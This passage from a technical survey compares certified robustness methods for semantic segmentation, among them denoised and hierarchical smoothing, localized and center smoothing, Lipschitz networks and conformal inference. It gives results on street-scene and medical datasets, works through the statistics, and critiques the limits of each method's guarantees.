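Denoising hardly reduces abstention. In the table above, the transformer version abstains more often than SegCertify in four of the six rows. It does reduce the number of certified wrong labels. On Pascal Context at σ = 0.5, SegCertify certifies the wrong class on about 42% of pixels, compared with about 6% for DenoiseCertify with the transformer. At σ = 1.0, the figures are 79% and 10%. When the noise is too strong, DenoiseCertify mostly returns ∅ instead of a wrong class.

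On Cityscapes, the transformer's accuracy and abstention rates add up to 100% or 101%, which would mean that none of the certified labels are wrong. That is implausible for a network that mislabels 6% of pixels without any noise. The two rates probably cover slightly different sets of pixels.

The main weakness is that the denoiser accepts only images of 256 × 256 pixels, so Laousy and colleagues shrink each noisy copy, denoise it and enlarge the result. Shrinking a Cityscapes image removes 31 of every 32 pixels. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high becomes 2.5 by 12.5 pixels, and enlarging the image does not restore the lost detail. This probably explains why mIoU on Cityscapes at σ = 0.25 is 0.41, compared with 0.59 for SegCertify.

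Shrinking also removes noise by itself, so some of the benefit might come from the resizing and not from the diffusion model. An experiment with an ordinary HRNetV2, trained without noise, helps to separate the two. Here both methods pass the image to the segmentation network at the stated scale:

| Scale on Cityscapes | σ | SegCertify | DenoiseCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
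| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

At quarter scale, where SegCertify also benefits from shrinking the image, the denoiser still raises accuracy from 0.34 to 0.78. The denoiser therefore greatly helps a network that has never seen noise, but for a network trained on noise it works much less well than shrinking the image, at least on Cityscapes.

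DenoiseCertify took 131 seconds for a full-size Cityscapes image with HRNetV2, up from 93 for SegCertify.

### Medical images

The same group applied the method to medical images, which are smaller and have few classes. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) used three sets of chest X-rays, one of skin lesions and one of colonoscopy images. They again used the denoiser trained on ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs and few medical images.

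They score the results with the Dice coefficient, the usual measure in medical imaging:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The Dice score ranks results for a single region in the same order as IoU but gives higher numbers. An IoU of 0.50 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.67.

On JSRT, a set of 247 chest X-rays, the certified Dice scores with one network architecture were:

| σ | Method | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Abstention |
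|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | SegCertify | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 4% |
| 0.25 | DenoiseCertify | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 1.00 | SegCertify | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 24% |
| 1.00 | DenoiseCertify | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

As on Cityscapes, SegCertify is slightly better than DenoiseCertify at the noise level its network was trained on, but fails at much higher noise levels. Large organs are still segmented well after strong noise and denoising. The clavicles are thin, and their score under DenoiseCertify falls from 0.78 to 0.28.

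For skin lesions, DenoiseCertify had a higher Dice score than SegCertify even at σ = 0.25 (0.85 against 0.79). At σ = 0.5, the scores were 0.83 and 0.41. Colonoscopy images were harder, and at σ = 0.5 DenoiseCertify scored only 0.45 and SegCertify 0.15.

The choice of network matters even when the denoiser is the same. On the Shenzhen X-rays, two of the three networks kept a Dice score of about 0.9 for the lungs up to σ = 1.0. The third network, DeepLabV2, had a score that fell from 0.80 at σ = 0.25 to 0.04 at σ = 1.0.

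The certified scores may be inflated, because Laousy and colleagues compute them "ignoring the abstain class". If this means that they leave abstained pixels out of the calculation, abstaining on difficult pixels raises the score. This could explain why SegCertify's certified Dice for the lungs is 0.96, higher than the 0.91 that its network scores on clean images without a certificate. The network may also do better on noisy images than on clean ones because it was trained on noise.

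### Training for consistent predictions

An alternative to adding a denoiser is to train the network to give the same answer on different noisy copies of an input. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) introduced this for classifiers by adding a term to the training loss that penalises disagreement between the copies. This improved certified robustness on three image-classification benchmarks, including ImageNet.

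Fischer and colleagues tried the same term on Cityscapes, averaging it over all pixels. At full scale with σ = 0.25, mIoU rose from 0.59 to 0.63, accuracy stayed at 0.88, and abention rose from 11% to 12%. At quarter scale, accuracy and mIoU were each 0.01 lower than with ordinary noise training. The term therefore helped the rarer classes a little at full scale but did not reduce abstention at this noise level. Fischer and colleagues call this version naive and expect segmentation to need its own adaptation.

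### Certifying a coarser class

Denoising and consistency training change the base model's predictions. AdaptiveCertify, from Anani and colleagues, keeps the predictions and changes what counts as agreement.

The method needs a class hierarchy, a tree whose lowest level holds the ordinary classes. In the tree for Cityscapes, "bus" belongs to "vehicle" at level 1 and to "dynamic obstacle" at level 2. Each class has at most one parent. The algorithm then works as follows:

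1. Run the base model on n₀ noisy copies. For each pixel, average the class probabilities that the network outputs (its posteriors).
2. Subtract the second-highest average from the highest. A small gap means that two classes compete, and the pixel gets a coarser level.
3. Take the class with the highest average as the guess, and replace it by its ancestor at the chosen level.
4. Run the base model on n fresh copies. Replace each pixel's label by its ancestor at that pixel's level, and count how often the guessed ancestor comes up.
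5. Apply the binomial test at threshold τ with Bonferroni's correction, as in SegCertify.

A base model might label a pixel on a delivery van "car" with probability 0.57, "truck" with 0.42 and "building" with 0.01. At τ = 0.75, SegCertify has to abstain, however many runs it uses. If the average posteriors in AdaptiveCertify's first batch are 0.54 for car and 0.43 for truck, the gap is 0.11. The published settings for Cityscapes appear to send pixels with a gap of 0.25 or less to level 1, so the guess becomes "vehicle". If the 100 fresh runs return car 57 times, truck 42 times and building once, the count for "vehicle" is 99. The p-value is 1 × 10⁻¹¹, well below the 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ that Bonferroni's correction requires, so AdaptiveCertify labels the pixel "vehicle".

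The guarantee follows from the same theorem, since replacing labels by their ancestors is another step at the end of the base model. Within R = 0.17, "vehicle" keeps more than half of the probability, but an attacker may still change the finer label from "car" to "truck" or "bus".

On an attacked image, the first batch may choose a different level for the same pixel, so AdaptiveCertify could return "car" instead of "vehicle". The two labels still cannot contradict each other, because "vehicle" and any label certified at the attacked image each have more than half of the probability there. The two groups of classes must therefore overlap, and in a tree this means that one contains the other.

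### Choosing the level on separate samples

Anani and colleagues choose both the level and the guess from the first batch, for the same reason SegCertify makes its guess there. If they chose after seeing the test counts, they could try many groups of classes and keep whichever passed, and each group would add another chance of passing by luck.

This precaution is generally necessary for choosing the guess, but it is stricter than necessary for choosing the level. Suppose the first batch has fixed the guess "car". The possible labels are then car, vehicle, dynamic obstacle and so on. Each contains the one before it, so their counts on the same runs never fall from one level to the next. Consider the coarsest label whose true probability is at most τ. If any label with a true probability of at most τ reaches the cutoff, this one does too, and the probability that it does is at most α/N. The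 risk of a false certificate is therefore no larger than in a single test, whichever level one picks after seeing the counts.

An algorithm could thus count at every level on the fresh runs and return the finest label that passes, without any thresholds for the gap. This would also help a pixel with average posteriors of 0.63 for car and 0.33 for truck. AdaptiveCertify assigns this pixel to level 0 because its gap is 0.30, and then most likely abstains.

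### Certified Information Gain

Certified accuracy can't compare the two methods fairly, because calling every pixel "obstacle" or "ground" would be both easy and often correct. Anani and colleagues instead give each pixel partial credit. Let |𝒴| be the number of ordinary classes and G the number of them that a label covers. A certified label that contains the true class earns

1 − log G / log |𝒴|,

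and a wrong label or an abstention earns nothing. The Certified Information Gain (CIG) of an image is the average over its pixels.

An ordinary class has G = 1 and earns full credit, so for SegCertify the CIG equals certified accuracy. If "vehicle" covers six of the 19 Cityscapes classes (car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle), it earns

1 − log 6 / log 19 ≈ 0.39.

"Human", which covers person and rider, scores 0.76. In a ten-pixel image with seven correct ordinary labels, one correct "vehicle" label, one wrong label and one abstention, the CIG is (7 + 0.39)/10 ≈ 0.74. SegCertify would score 0.70 if it abstained on the "vehicle" pixel.

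The formula measures how far a label narrows down a list of equally likely classes. It doesn't account for how common the classes are or how much the distinction matters. Splitting "truck" into three types of truck would lower the credit for "vehicle", although a driver would learn exactly as much from that label as before.

### Results on four datasets

With σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 and n = 100, the results on the first 100 images of each dataset were:

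| Dataset | Classes | Abstention, SegCertify | Abstention, AdaptiveCertify | CIG, SegCertify | CIG, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19 | 7.3% | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC | 19 | 21.8% | 16.4% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pascal Context | 59 | 20.6% | 16.1% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| COCO-Stuff | 171 | 21.7% | 14.2% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

COCO-Stuff, a set of varied everyday scenes, benefits most because it has many closely related classes. The predicted labels of its abstained pixels often alternate between dirt, grass, gravel, sand and other ground. Some rare classes gain far more than average. The share of certified "toaster" pixels in COCO-Stuff rose by 65 percentage points.

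The CIG rises by only one or two points. On COCO-Stuff, 7.5% of pixels gain a label. A correct label that covers ten of the 171 classes scores 0.55, so if all the new labels were correct and about that specific, the CIG would rise by about four points instead of two. Some of the new labels must be wrong or very coarse, or some pixels that SegCertify labels precisely must have moved to a coarser class. It is not possible to tell which from the published scores.

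Anani and colleagues chose the gap thresholds by searching for the values that maximised the CIG on the first 100 test images of each dataset, the same images used in the table. On Cityscapes they compared more than 63 settings. Because they tuned only three thresholds, the effect on the scores is probably small, but a one-point gain is also small. The certificates are valid even if the thresholds are poorly chosen.

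### Whether abstention can rise

Anani and colleagues state that AdaptiveCertify never abstains more often than a version without the hierarchy. They argue that moving a pixel to a coarser level can only raise its count and so lower its p-value. In their experiments, abstention fell in all 24 combinations of dataset, noise level and threshold.

The argument is correct if both algorithms use the same noisy runs, the same guesses and the same correction. But their guesses can differ, because SegCertify guesses the class that comes first in most of the n₀ runs, while AdaptiveCertify guesses the class with the highest average posterior. Suppose that in nine of ten runs the network gives "road" 0.51 and "car" 0.49, and in the tenth it gives "car" 1.00. SegCertify guesses "road". The average posteriors are 0.46 for road and 0.54 for car, so AdaptiveCertify moves to level 1 and guesses "vehicle".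 If 98 of the 100 fresh runs then return "road", SegCertify labels the pixel and AdaptiveCertify abstains.

The second exception arises because AdaptiveCertify uses Bonferroni's correction. SegCertify with Holm's procedure can label some Cityscapes pixels with 97 agreeing runs that Bonferroni's correction would leave unlabeled. Both exceptions are easy to remove by taking the guess from the majority and using Holm's procedure in both algorithms. They should also be rare, so the claim should usually hold in practice, but the algorithm as published doesn't guarantee it.

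### Who chooses the hierarchy

The statistics work for any tree, so they don't determine which classes to group together. Anani and colleagues designed the trees for Cityscapes and Pascal Context themselves and took the COCO-Stuff tree from the dataset. All three trees group classes by meaning.

They argue that a self-driving car is better off knowing whether some pixels are drivable than receiving no label. This is true of some groups, such as vehicles. A planner will usually stop for both cars and trucks, so the label "vehicle" loses little. In their tree for street scenes, "road" has no coarser class, so a pixel whose predicted label alternates between road and sidewalk still gets ∅. This is safer than a label such as "flat surface", which would hide where pedestrians walk.

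Other groups are less useful. The Pascal Context tree combines grass, mountain and sky into "nature", a label that no vehicle or robot on the ground could act on. At the coarsest level for street scenes, a building and a person are both an "obstacle". That label is enough to avoid hitting either, but not to tell whether the obstacle might step into the road.

For a particular application, I would build the tree by grouping classes that call for the same action. A planner might use the groups "may drive here", "may move" and "fixed". The certificate would be just as valid, provided that the groups are fixed before sampling. Each class can have only one parent, so we would have to choose, for example, whether a bicycle is a vehicle or a vulnerable road user. The CIG would also be a poor score for such a tree, because it is based on the number of classes and doesn't account for consequences.

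### Certifying attribution maps

Anani and colleagues (2025) apply SegCertify's test to attribution maps, which score each pixel's contribution to a classifier's decision. Small changes to an image can alter these scores a lot without changing the predicted class.

They give label 1 to the top K% of pixels in each noisy copy and label 0 to the rest. They set σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75 and n = 100, which gives R = 0.10. An image of 224 × 224 pixels requires 50,176 tests, and a pixel passes the Bonferroni correction if at least 96 of its 100 runs agree. Repeating the procedure for several values of K and overlaying the results produces a map with certified grades of importance.

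They compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images that two of the classifiers had labelled with high confidence. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best overall. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and records how the classifier's output changes, while LRP passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer. Most gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels when applied to the input image, because noise reorders their scores completely.

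A map can have a high share of certified pixels and still be uninformative. Two gradient methods, applied to the network's last layer, had the highest share, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. Anani and colleagues therefore added a localisation test. They put four images of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and measured the share of certified important pixels that fell in the image of the right class. The two gradient methods did no better than chance. LRP, RISE and a method that slides a grey patch across the image were nearly perfect at K = 10%.

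They also deleted the certified important pixels step by step and recorded the classifier's confidence. For scores on the input image, confidence dropped most steeply with LRP and RISE. At the last layer, it also dropped steeply with the two gradient methods, although they had failed the localisation test. Deleting a grid of pixels probably disrupts the classifier wherever the grid lies.

The share of certified pixels is especially misleading when K is small. Suppose a useless method ranks the pixels at random on every run. At K = 5%, each pixel receives label 0 with probability 0.95, and SegCertify certifies it as unimportant about 44% of the time. With more runs, SegCertify would certify nearly all the pixels. At K = 50%, the same method would get almost no certified pixels. The share of pixels certified as important is a better measure at small K, since it would be zero for a random ranking.

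When Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95, the number of certified pixels dropped to zero for every method. The cause was too few samples, as in SegCertify's collapse on Cityscapes. An image of this size needs at least 346 samples at that threshold.

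## Guarantees for the segmentation as a whole

SegCertify guarantees that no perturbation shorter than R can change a certified label. It guarantees nothing beyond R, although a slightly longer perturbation might change only a few labels. Someone who can tolerate some wrong pixels needs to know how many labels a single perturbation of a given size can change.

Separate radii for each pixel give only a loose guarantee for the whole segmentation. One can count the pixels whose radius exceeds the attack size and assume that the attack changes the labels of all the others. But then the attacker is assumed to be able to use a different perturbation against each pixel, whereas a real attack has to change all the labels with the same one.

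### Two pixels and one perturbation

Suppose a network labels two pixels, using only the left half of the image for one and only the right half for the other. Each label changes once the perturbation in its half reaches a length of 0.2. A perturbation with a total length of 0.25 can therefore change either label. Changing both requires 0.2 in each half, for a total length of √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28. Every perturbation of length 0.25 therefore leaves at least one label unchanged, even though neither label has a certificate at that length.

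Two attacks can also be mutually exclusive. If one label changes only when a certain pixel gets brighter, and another changes only when that pixel gets darker, no perturbation changes both labels.

Let Sᵢ(δ) be 1 if label i survives the perturbation δ and 0 if it does not. Then

Σᵢ min_δ Sᵢ(δ) ≤ min_δ Σᵢ Sᵢ(δ).

The left side uses the worst perturbation for each label separately, while the right side uses the single perturbation that does the most damage overall. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

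Euclidean radii alone can't show this difference. If all we know about each pixel is a ball around x, a single perturbation of length ε in any direction leaves every ball of radius less than ε, so both counts are the same. A better bound requires knowing which parts of the image each label depends on.

### Collective certificates

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues derived such a bound for graph neural networks in *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023, first released in 2021). These networks label the nodes of a graph, such as the articles in a citation network. If the neural network has k layers, a node's label depends only on its receptive field, the nodes at most k steps away. Changes outside this field cannot affect the label, so the node's certificate can ignore them.

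The method combines the certificates of the individual nodes as follows:

1. For each node, an existing method supplies the smallest number of changes that it cannot prove harmless.
2. The attacker has a fixed total number of changes to distribute over the graph.
3. A node counts as lost only if its own receptive field contains at least the number of changes from step 1.
4. An optimisation program finds the distribution that loses the most nodes. All the others are certain to survive, though the program does not say which nodes an actual attack would spare.

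Solving this exactly is slow because each node must count as either lost or not. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow nodes to be partly lost, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This gives the attacker more freedom than a real attacker has, so the computed number of surviving nodes may be too low but never too high, and the certificate stays valid.

On Citeseer, a citation network, the average number of certifiable feature changes rose from 7 to 351. The gain is large because a graph has many separate neighbourhoods, and the attacker has to change features in each of them.

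That result does not carry over to images. The method would apply to any segmentation network with small receptive fields, but modern networks use context from most or all of the image. If every receptive field covers the whole image, every change counts against every pixel, and the program returns the same number as certifying each pixel separately.

### Localized smoothing

Many networks use the whole image to label each pixel but rely mostly on nearby pixels. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) exploits this by smoothing each pixel's label with its own noise, which is weak near that pixel and stronger further away.

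Suppose the noise for one label has standard deviation s_d at input value d, and the label's top-class probability under that noise is q. The label then survives every perturbation δ with

Σ_d δ_d² / s_d² < (Φ⁻¹(q))².

If all the s_d equal σ, this is the usual ball with radius σΦ⁻¹(q). With unequal noise, it is an ellipsoid that extends further where the noise is stronger. Labels in different places have ellipsoids of different shapes, which the optimisation program uses to account for where an attacker has to put the perturbation.

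In the two-pixel example, let the noise be 0.2 in a pixel's own half of the image and 0.8 in the other half, and let q be 0.90 for both labels. The attacker can change one label with a perturbation of length 0.26 in that pixel's half, but needs a length of at least 0.35 to change both. With noise of 0.2 everywhere and the same q, the guarantee for both labels ends at 0.26.

For a whole image, the program chooses the squared change b_d at each input value. It minimises the number of surviving labels, Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to

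Σ_d b_d / s²_(i,d) ≥ (1 − tᵢ)(Φ⁻¹(qᵢ))² for every label i, and Σ_d b_d ≤ ε².

The variable tᵢ is 1 if label i survives, and the first condition allows it to be 0 only if the perturbation lies outside that label's ellipsoid. The sum can run over all labels or, for a lower bound on accuracy, over only the correct ones. It could also run over the pixels of a single pedestrian.

Separate noisy copies for every pixel would take far too much computation, so Schuchardt and colleagues divide the image into a grid and use the same noise for all the labels in one cell. The noise rises linearly with distance, from σ_min in that cell towards σ_max. The network labels the full image each time, but only the labels in that cell are used. The program can then work with one budget per cell, and it also rounds the values (Φ⁻¹(qᵢ))² down to a limited number of levels. On half-size Cityscapes images with 24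 cells and 2,048 levels, this reduces the number of variables from about 2.1 million to about 49,000.

The lower bounds on q must all hold at once, so the method, like SegCertify, needs a correction for multiple tests. The image experiments use Holm's correction with α = 0.01, ten times the failure probability in SegCertify's experiments. For graphs, localized smoothing uses Bonferroni's correction.

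### What localized smoothing gained

The main image experiments use 100 images from PASCAL VOC at half size and a U-Net, a convolutional segmentation network. Schuchardt and colleagues compare methods by mIoU and by average certifiable radius (the area under the curve of certified accuracy against attack size). Their version of SegCertify gives each pixel its own radius, and they count abstentions as errors for both methods.

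With noise between 0.15 and 1.0, the combined certificate from the optimisation program still guarantees some correct labels up to an attack size of 1.15, while the separate certificates end at 0.45. The limit of 0.45 comes from the sampling. With 41,500 pixels per image and 10,240 runs per pixel, even full agreement among the runs proves only that q is at least about 0.9985, so no radius can exceed 0.15 × 2.97 ≈ 0.45.

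In one comparison, SegCertify with σ = 0.1 had an mIoU of 46.3% and an average certifiable radius of 0.24. Localized smoothing with noise between 0.09 and 0.2 reached about 52.4% and 0.25.

However, a grid of 3 × 5 cells needs 15 sets of noisy copies. If SegCertify may use the same total number of runs, it gets 15 times as many for each pixel, and most of the advantage disappears:

| Images and network | Runs per pixel, localized smoothing | Runs per pixel, SegCertify | Where localized smoothing does better |
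|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, U-Net | 10,240 | 10,240 | mIoU above 35.3% |
| PASCAL VOC, U-Net | 10,240 | 153,600 | mIoU of 52.4% to 57.8%, or above 60.8% |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabV3 | 153,600 | 153,600 | mIoU below about 21% |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabV3 | 6,400 | 153,600 | mIoU below about 11% |

On Cityscapes, localized smoothing does better only for models too inaccurate to be of much use. The network runs for the last row, 6,400 in each of 24 cells, took 1,204 seconds per image. At the same rate, those for the third row would take about eight hours per image. The optimisation takes only 2.8 seconds for each attack size.

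### When labels depend on distant context

Localized smoothing works only if strong noise far from a pixel hardly affects its label. In the two-pixel example, suppose each pixel shows a grey surface that could be road or wall, and the network uses the other half of the image to classify it. The strong noise there might lower q from 0.90 to 0.80. An attack of length 0.17 could then change one label, and an attack of length 0.23 could change both, whereas uniform noise of 0.2 protected both labels up to 0.26. Localized smoothing would therefore guarantee fewer labels than uniform noise for attacks of length between 0.17 and 0.26, and no more at any other length.

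This may be what happened on Cityscapes. DeepLabV3 uses dilated convolutions, filters that skip over pixels to cover a larger area, so its labels may depend more on distant parts of the image than U-Net's do. Schuchardt and colleagues mention two other possible causes, and the experiments do not separate the effects of the three. They had trained the Cityscapes networks on uniform noise to save computation, and distance on a grid may be a poor measure of which regions matter for a label.

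In a further test, U-Net labelled each quarter of the image without seeing the rest. Localized smoothing then gave clearly larger certificates than SegCertify at the same mIoU, but hiding the rest of the image lowers the quality of the segmentation.

Localized smoothing with a one-cell grid is the same as SegCertify with separate radii. Allowing finer grids therefore never makes the best available certificate worse, though testing several grids takes more computation.

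### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) treats the whole output as a single object and guarantees a limit on how much it can change, as measured by a distance function that the user chooses. For masks, the natural choice is the Jaccard distance, 1 − IoU. If the distance between the masks for a clean and an attacked image is at most 0.2, their IoU is at least 0.8.

The smoothed output at x is the centre of the smallest ball, under this distance, that contains at least half of the outputs on noisy copies of x. A few very different outputs have little effect on this centre.

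The certificate uses a ball of radius R around the output at x, large enough to contain more than half of the noisy outputs at x + δ for every perturbation δ within the permitted size. The smoothed output at x + δ is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of those same noisy outputs. This second ball has a radius of at most R, because the first ball also contains at least half of them. Since one ball contains more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, they share at least one output y. This y is within R of both centres, so by the triangle inequality the centres are at most 2R apart.

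The shift bound for a single label determines how large R must be. With σ = 0.25 and attacks of size up to 0.17, if a little over 75% of the outputs at x are inside the ball, more than half will still be inside it under attack. SegCertify's τ at the same radius is also 75%.

Finding the exact centre is too slow for many distance functions. Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the other samples, which weakens the bound from 2R to 3R. In the example above, with 10,000 runs for the certificate and their allowances for sampling error, about 80% of the outputs must lie within R of this central output. If 80% of the noisy masks of a pedestrian have an IoU of at least 0.95 with the central mask, R is 0.05. The mask on any attacked image within 0.17 of the clean image then has an IoU of at least 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85 with the mask on the clean image.

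Small objects get a much weaker guarantee. If a pedestrian's 20 × 50 pixel mask shrinks by one pixel on every side, its IoU with the original is 18 × 48 / 1,000 ≈ 0.86. If 20% of the noisy masks differ by at least this much, the guaranteed IoU falls to 0.59. If the shrinkage is two pixels on every side, it falls to 0.21.

Kumar and Goldstein certified overlap for the rectangle that a face detector draws around a face, but did not test segmentation masks. For attacks of length 0.1 to 0.5 and noise of half that length, the median guarantee over 50 images was an IoU of at least 0.8. Certifying one example took one to three minutes across their experiments. For masks, choosing the centre would add a lot of computation because it requires comparing every pair of samples, which is about 12.5 million pairs for the 5,000 samples used for the faces.

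Center smoothing gives one guarantee per image, so it needs no correction for the number of pixels. It also returns a mask without abstained pixels, but the guarantee does not show where the mask may change. Schuchardt and colleagues tested it on PASCAL VOC, measuring distance by the number of differing labels. To get a lower bound on accuracy, they had to assume that an attacker changes the correct labels first. If 85% of the labels are correct and 9% could change, only 76% count as certified. In their experiment with separately labelled quarters, both SegCertify and localized smoothing gave better combinations of mIoU and certified radius than center smoothing.

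### Networks with a bounded rate of change

Massena and colleagues compute certificates without noise or sampling by using an L-Lipschitz network, whose output can change at most L times as fast as its input. The output here is a single vector containing the scores of all classes at all pixels, so an attack of length ε can change the scores by at most Lε in total, and this limit is shared among the pixels.

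Computing the exact rate of an ordinary network is impractical, so Massena and colleagues build theirs from layers that each have a rate of at most 1, mainly by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal. The rate of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' rates. Where N branches join, the network scales the result by 1/√N if the branches are placed side by side and by 1/N if they are added. Standard attention layers have no such bound, which rules out most transformers, so Massena and colleagues use a version of DeepLabV3.

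The gap between a pixel's two highest scores gives its radius. The certificate on pixel accuracy adds up the squared radii, smallest first, until the total reaches the squared length of the attack. Suppose 100,000 pixels each have a radius of 0.001 and all the others are much more stable. An attack of length 0.1 has a squared length of 0.01, and each of the 100,000 pixels adds 0.000001 to the total, so the attack can change at most 10,000 labels. Certifying each pixel separately would give a bound of 100,000, because the attack is longer than each of their radii.

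Radii this small appear typical. On Cityscapes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the guaranteed accuracy is 81.8% at a radius of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17, a difference of about 47,000 pixels. Dividing the increase in squared radius (0.17² − 0.1²) equally among these pixels gives each a radius of roughly 0.0006, so almost none of them would have a useful certificate on its own.

SegCertify reaches 83.1% and 84.8% in the same paper, which is slightly better at the smaller radius and clearly better at the larger one. The comparison is approximate because the two methods used differently trained networks, and the Lipschitz figures cover the whole test set while SegCertify's cover 100 images.

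The Lipschitz network took about 0.1 seconds per image and SegCertify took about a minute, hence the claim that the new method is about 600 times faster. With precomputed p-values, SegCertify would need only about 4 seconds for 120 runs, so the factor would probably be closer to 40. Even then, only the Lipschitz network could process camera images in real time.

A second comparison tested both methods with the same Lipschitz network on small photographs of cats and dogs. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 runs to beat the Lipschitz bound at a radius of 0.1. The comparison favours the Lipschitz bound because the network was built for it.

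The constraint also lowers accuracy on clean images. Trained for accuracy alone, the Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3 labelled 92.1% of Cityscapes pixels correctly with an mIoU of 51.8%, compared with 94.4% and 64.6% for the unconstrained version. The gaps between the Lipschitz version's scores were still too small for useful certificates, so the certified results come from a network trained for larger gaps, which reduced accuracy somewhat further.

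The same calculation can bound other measures. For endoscopy images, Massena and colleagues bound the share of polyp pixels that an attack could hide. The bound is 61% at a radius of 0.1 and 87% at 0.3, so the certificate excludes very little. In deployment, where nobody knows the true labels, one can apply the calculation to the network's own predictions and bound how many of them an attack could change.

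### Conformal inference

The method of Hashemi and colleagues also applies to the segmentation network itself, without smoothing or special training. It draws perturbed images at random from the set of permitted perturbations. In the Cityscapes experiment, that set is the Euclidean ball of radius R around the image, sampled uniformly.

In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. Run the network on a first batch of perturbed images, and record the average of every class score at every pixel and how much it varies.
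2. Run it on m new perturbed images. For each one, find the score that deviates most from its average relative to its usual variation, and keep only that largest deviation.
3. Sort the m deviations and take one near the top, such as the second largest. It defines an interval around the average of every class score.
4. Call a pixel robust if the interval of its original class lies entirely above the intervals of all other classes.

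The second step reduces each image to a single number, so the guarantee covers all the robust pixels together without a correction for multiple tests.

For Cityscapes, the method draws m = 921 random perturbations and uses the second-largest deviation. With a confidence of 0.997, at least 99% of new perturbations drawn in the same way leave every robust label unchanged. The confidence is below 1 because the 921 samples may be unrepresentative.

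Using the same HRNetV2 network, Hashemi and colleagues compared the share of uncertified pixels, averaged over 200 images, with published abstention rates:

| σ | τ | R | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

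(The values of σ and τ apply only to the two smoothing methods.)

The last column is not comparable with the other two. SegCertify and AdaptiveCertify cover every perturbation in the ball. The conformal guarantee allows up to 1% of random perturbations to change a certified label, so an attacker may still find one that does.

A random perturbation is also almost harmless in an image with six million colour values. A random perturbation of length 0.17 typically moves the image by only 0.17/√6,291,456 ≈ 0.00007 along any direction chosen in advance. An attacker can move it the full 0.17 in the most damaging direction, about 2,500 times as far. The weak effect of random perturbations would explain why the share of uncertified pixels barely rises when the radius grows fivefold. The table mostly shows that HRNetV2 is stable under very faint random noise.

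Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ and suggest, as future work, using a robust form of conformal inference to extend theirs to the worst-case distribution. This would be a large step, since an attacker who always picks the most damaging image is about as far from uniform sampling as possible. The existing guarantee is the appropriate one for random faults with a known distribution, such as sensor noise.

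The paper's main contribution is a refinement that the Cityscapes comparison does not use. Separate intervals make the bounds too wide because they do not account for how the scores vary together. The refined method reduces the outputs from the first batch to their main directions of variation and forms their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. A "clipping block" moves each new output to the nearest point of the hull, and conformal inference then bounds only the remaining error.

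With 8,000 samples, the refined method took 6 to 18 minutes per image and achieved 99.9% coverage with 0.997 confidence on two medical datasets and one street-scene dataset. On one street scene, the scores from a million further random perturbations spanned about 53% of the computed range, so the bounds were roughly twice as wide as the observed variation.

### Reachability analysis

Deterministic reachability analysis covers the worst case without sampling. Like the deterministic method for point clouds, it follows the whole set of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer and certifies a label if no other class can score higher.

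An exact analysis often has to split the set, because a unit in the network may be active for some inputs and inactive for others. The number of pieces can grow exponentially. Approximate analyses enclose the pieces in a simpler, larger shape, which keeps the guarantees valid but leaves more pixels undecided.

Hashemi and colleagues tried two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and NNV, on three segmentation networks with 5 to 15 million parameters. Both tools ran out of memory on a machine with 48 GB of graphics memory and 512 GB of main memory. HRNetV2 has about 66 million parameters, but according to Massena and colleagues, a leading competition for such tools has used only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million.

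### The guarantees side by side

The compute requirements marked † come from different networks, image sizes and hardware, so they are not directly comparable. A guarantee marked ‡ does not cover the worst case, so the method's share of certified pixels cannot be compared with that of any other method in the table.

| Method | Object certified | Perturbations covered | Source of randomness | Confidence | Constraints on the model | Cost per input |
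|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify | each label it returns | all up to Euclidean length R | Gaussian noise | 0.999 per image | must work on noisy images | 93 s, full-size Cityscapes † |
| Collective certificates | number of surviving node labels | a limited number of changes to a graph | that of the individual certificates, if any | that of the individual certificates | small receptive fields | individual certificates plus a linear program |
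| Localized smoothing | number of surviving labels | all up to a chosen Euclidean length | Gaussian noise that varies by region | 0.99 per image | must work on noisy images and rely mainly on nearby pixels | 1,204 s, half-size Cityscapes † |
| Center smoothing | distance between the outputs, such as 1 − IoU | all up to a chosen Euclidean length | Gaussian noise | 0.99 per input | outputs must vary little under noise | 1 to 3 minutes, not tested on masks by its authors † |
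| Lipschitz network | minimum accuracy, or number of surviving labels | all up to a chosen Euclidean length | none | certain | bounded rate of change in every layer | 0.1 s, Cityscapes at 1024 × 1024 † |
| Conformal inference | all robust labels together | at least 99% of random perturbations ‡ | randomly perturbed images | 0.997 | none | 210 s, Cityscapes † |
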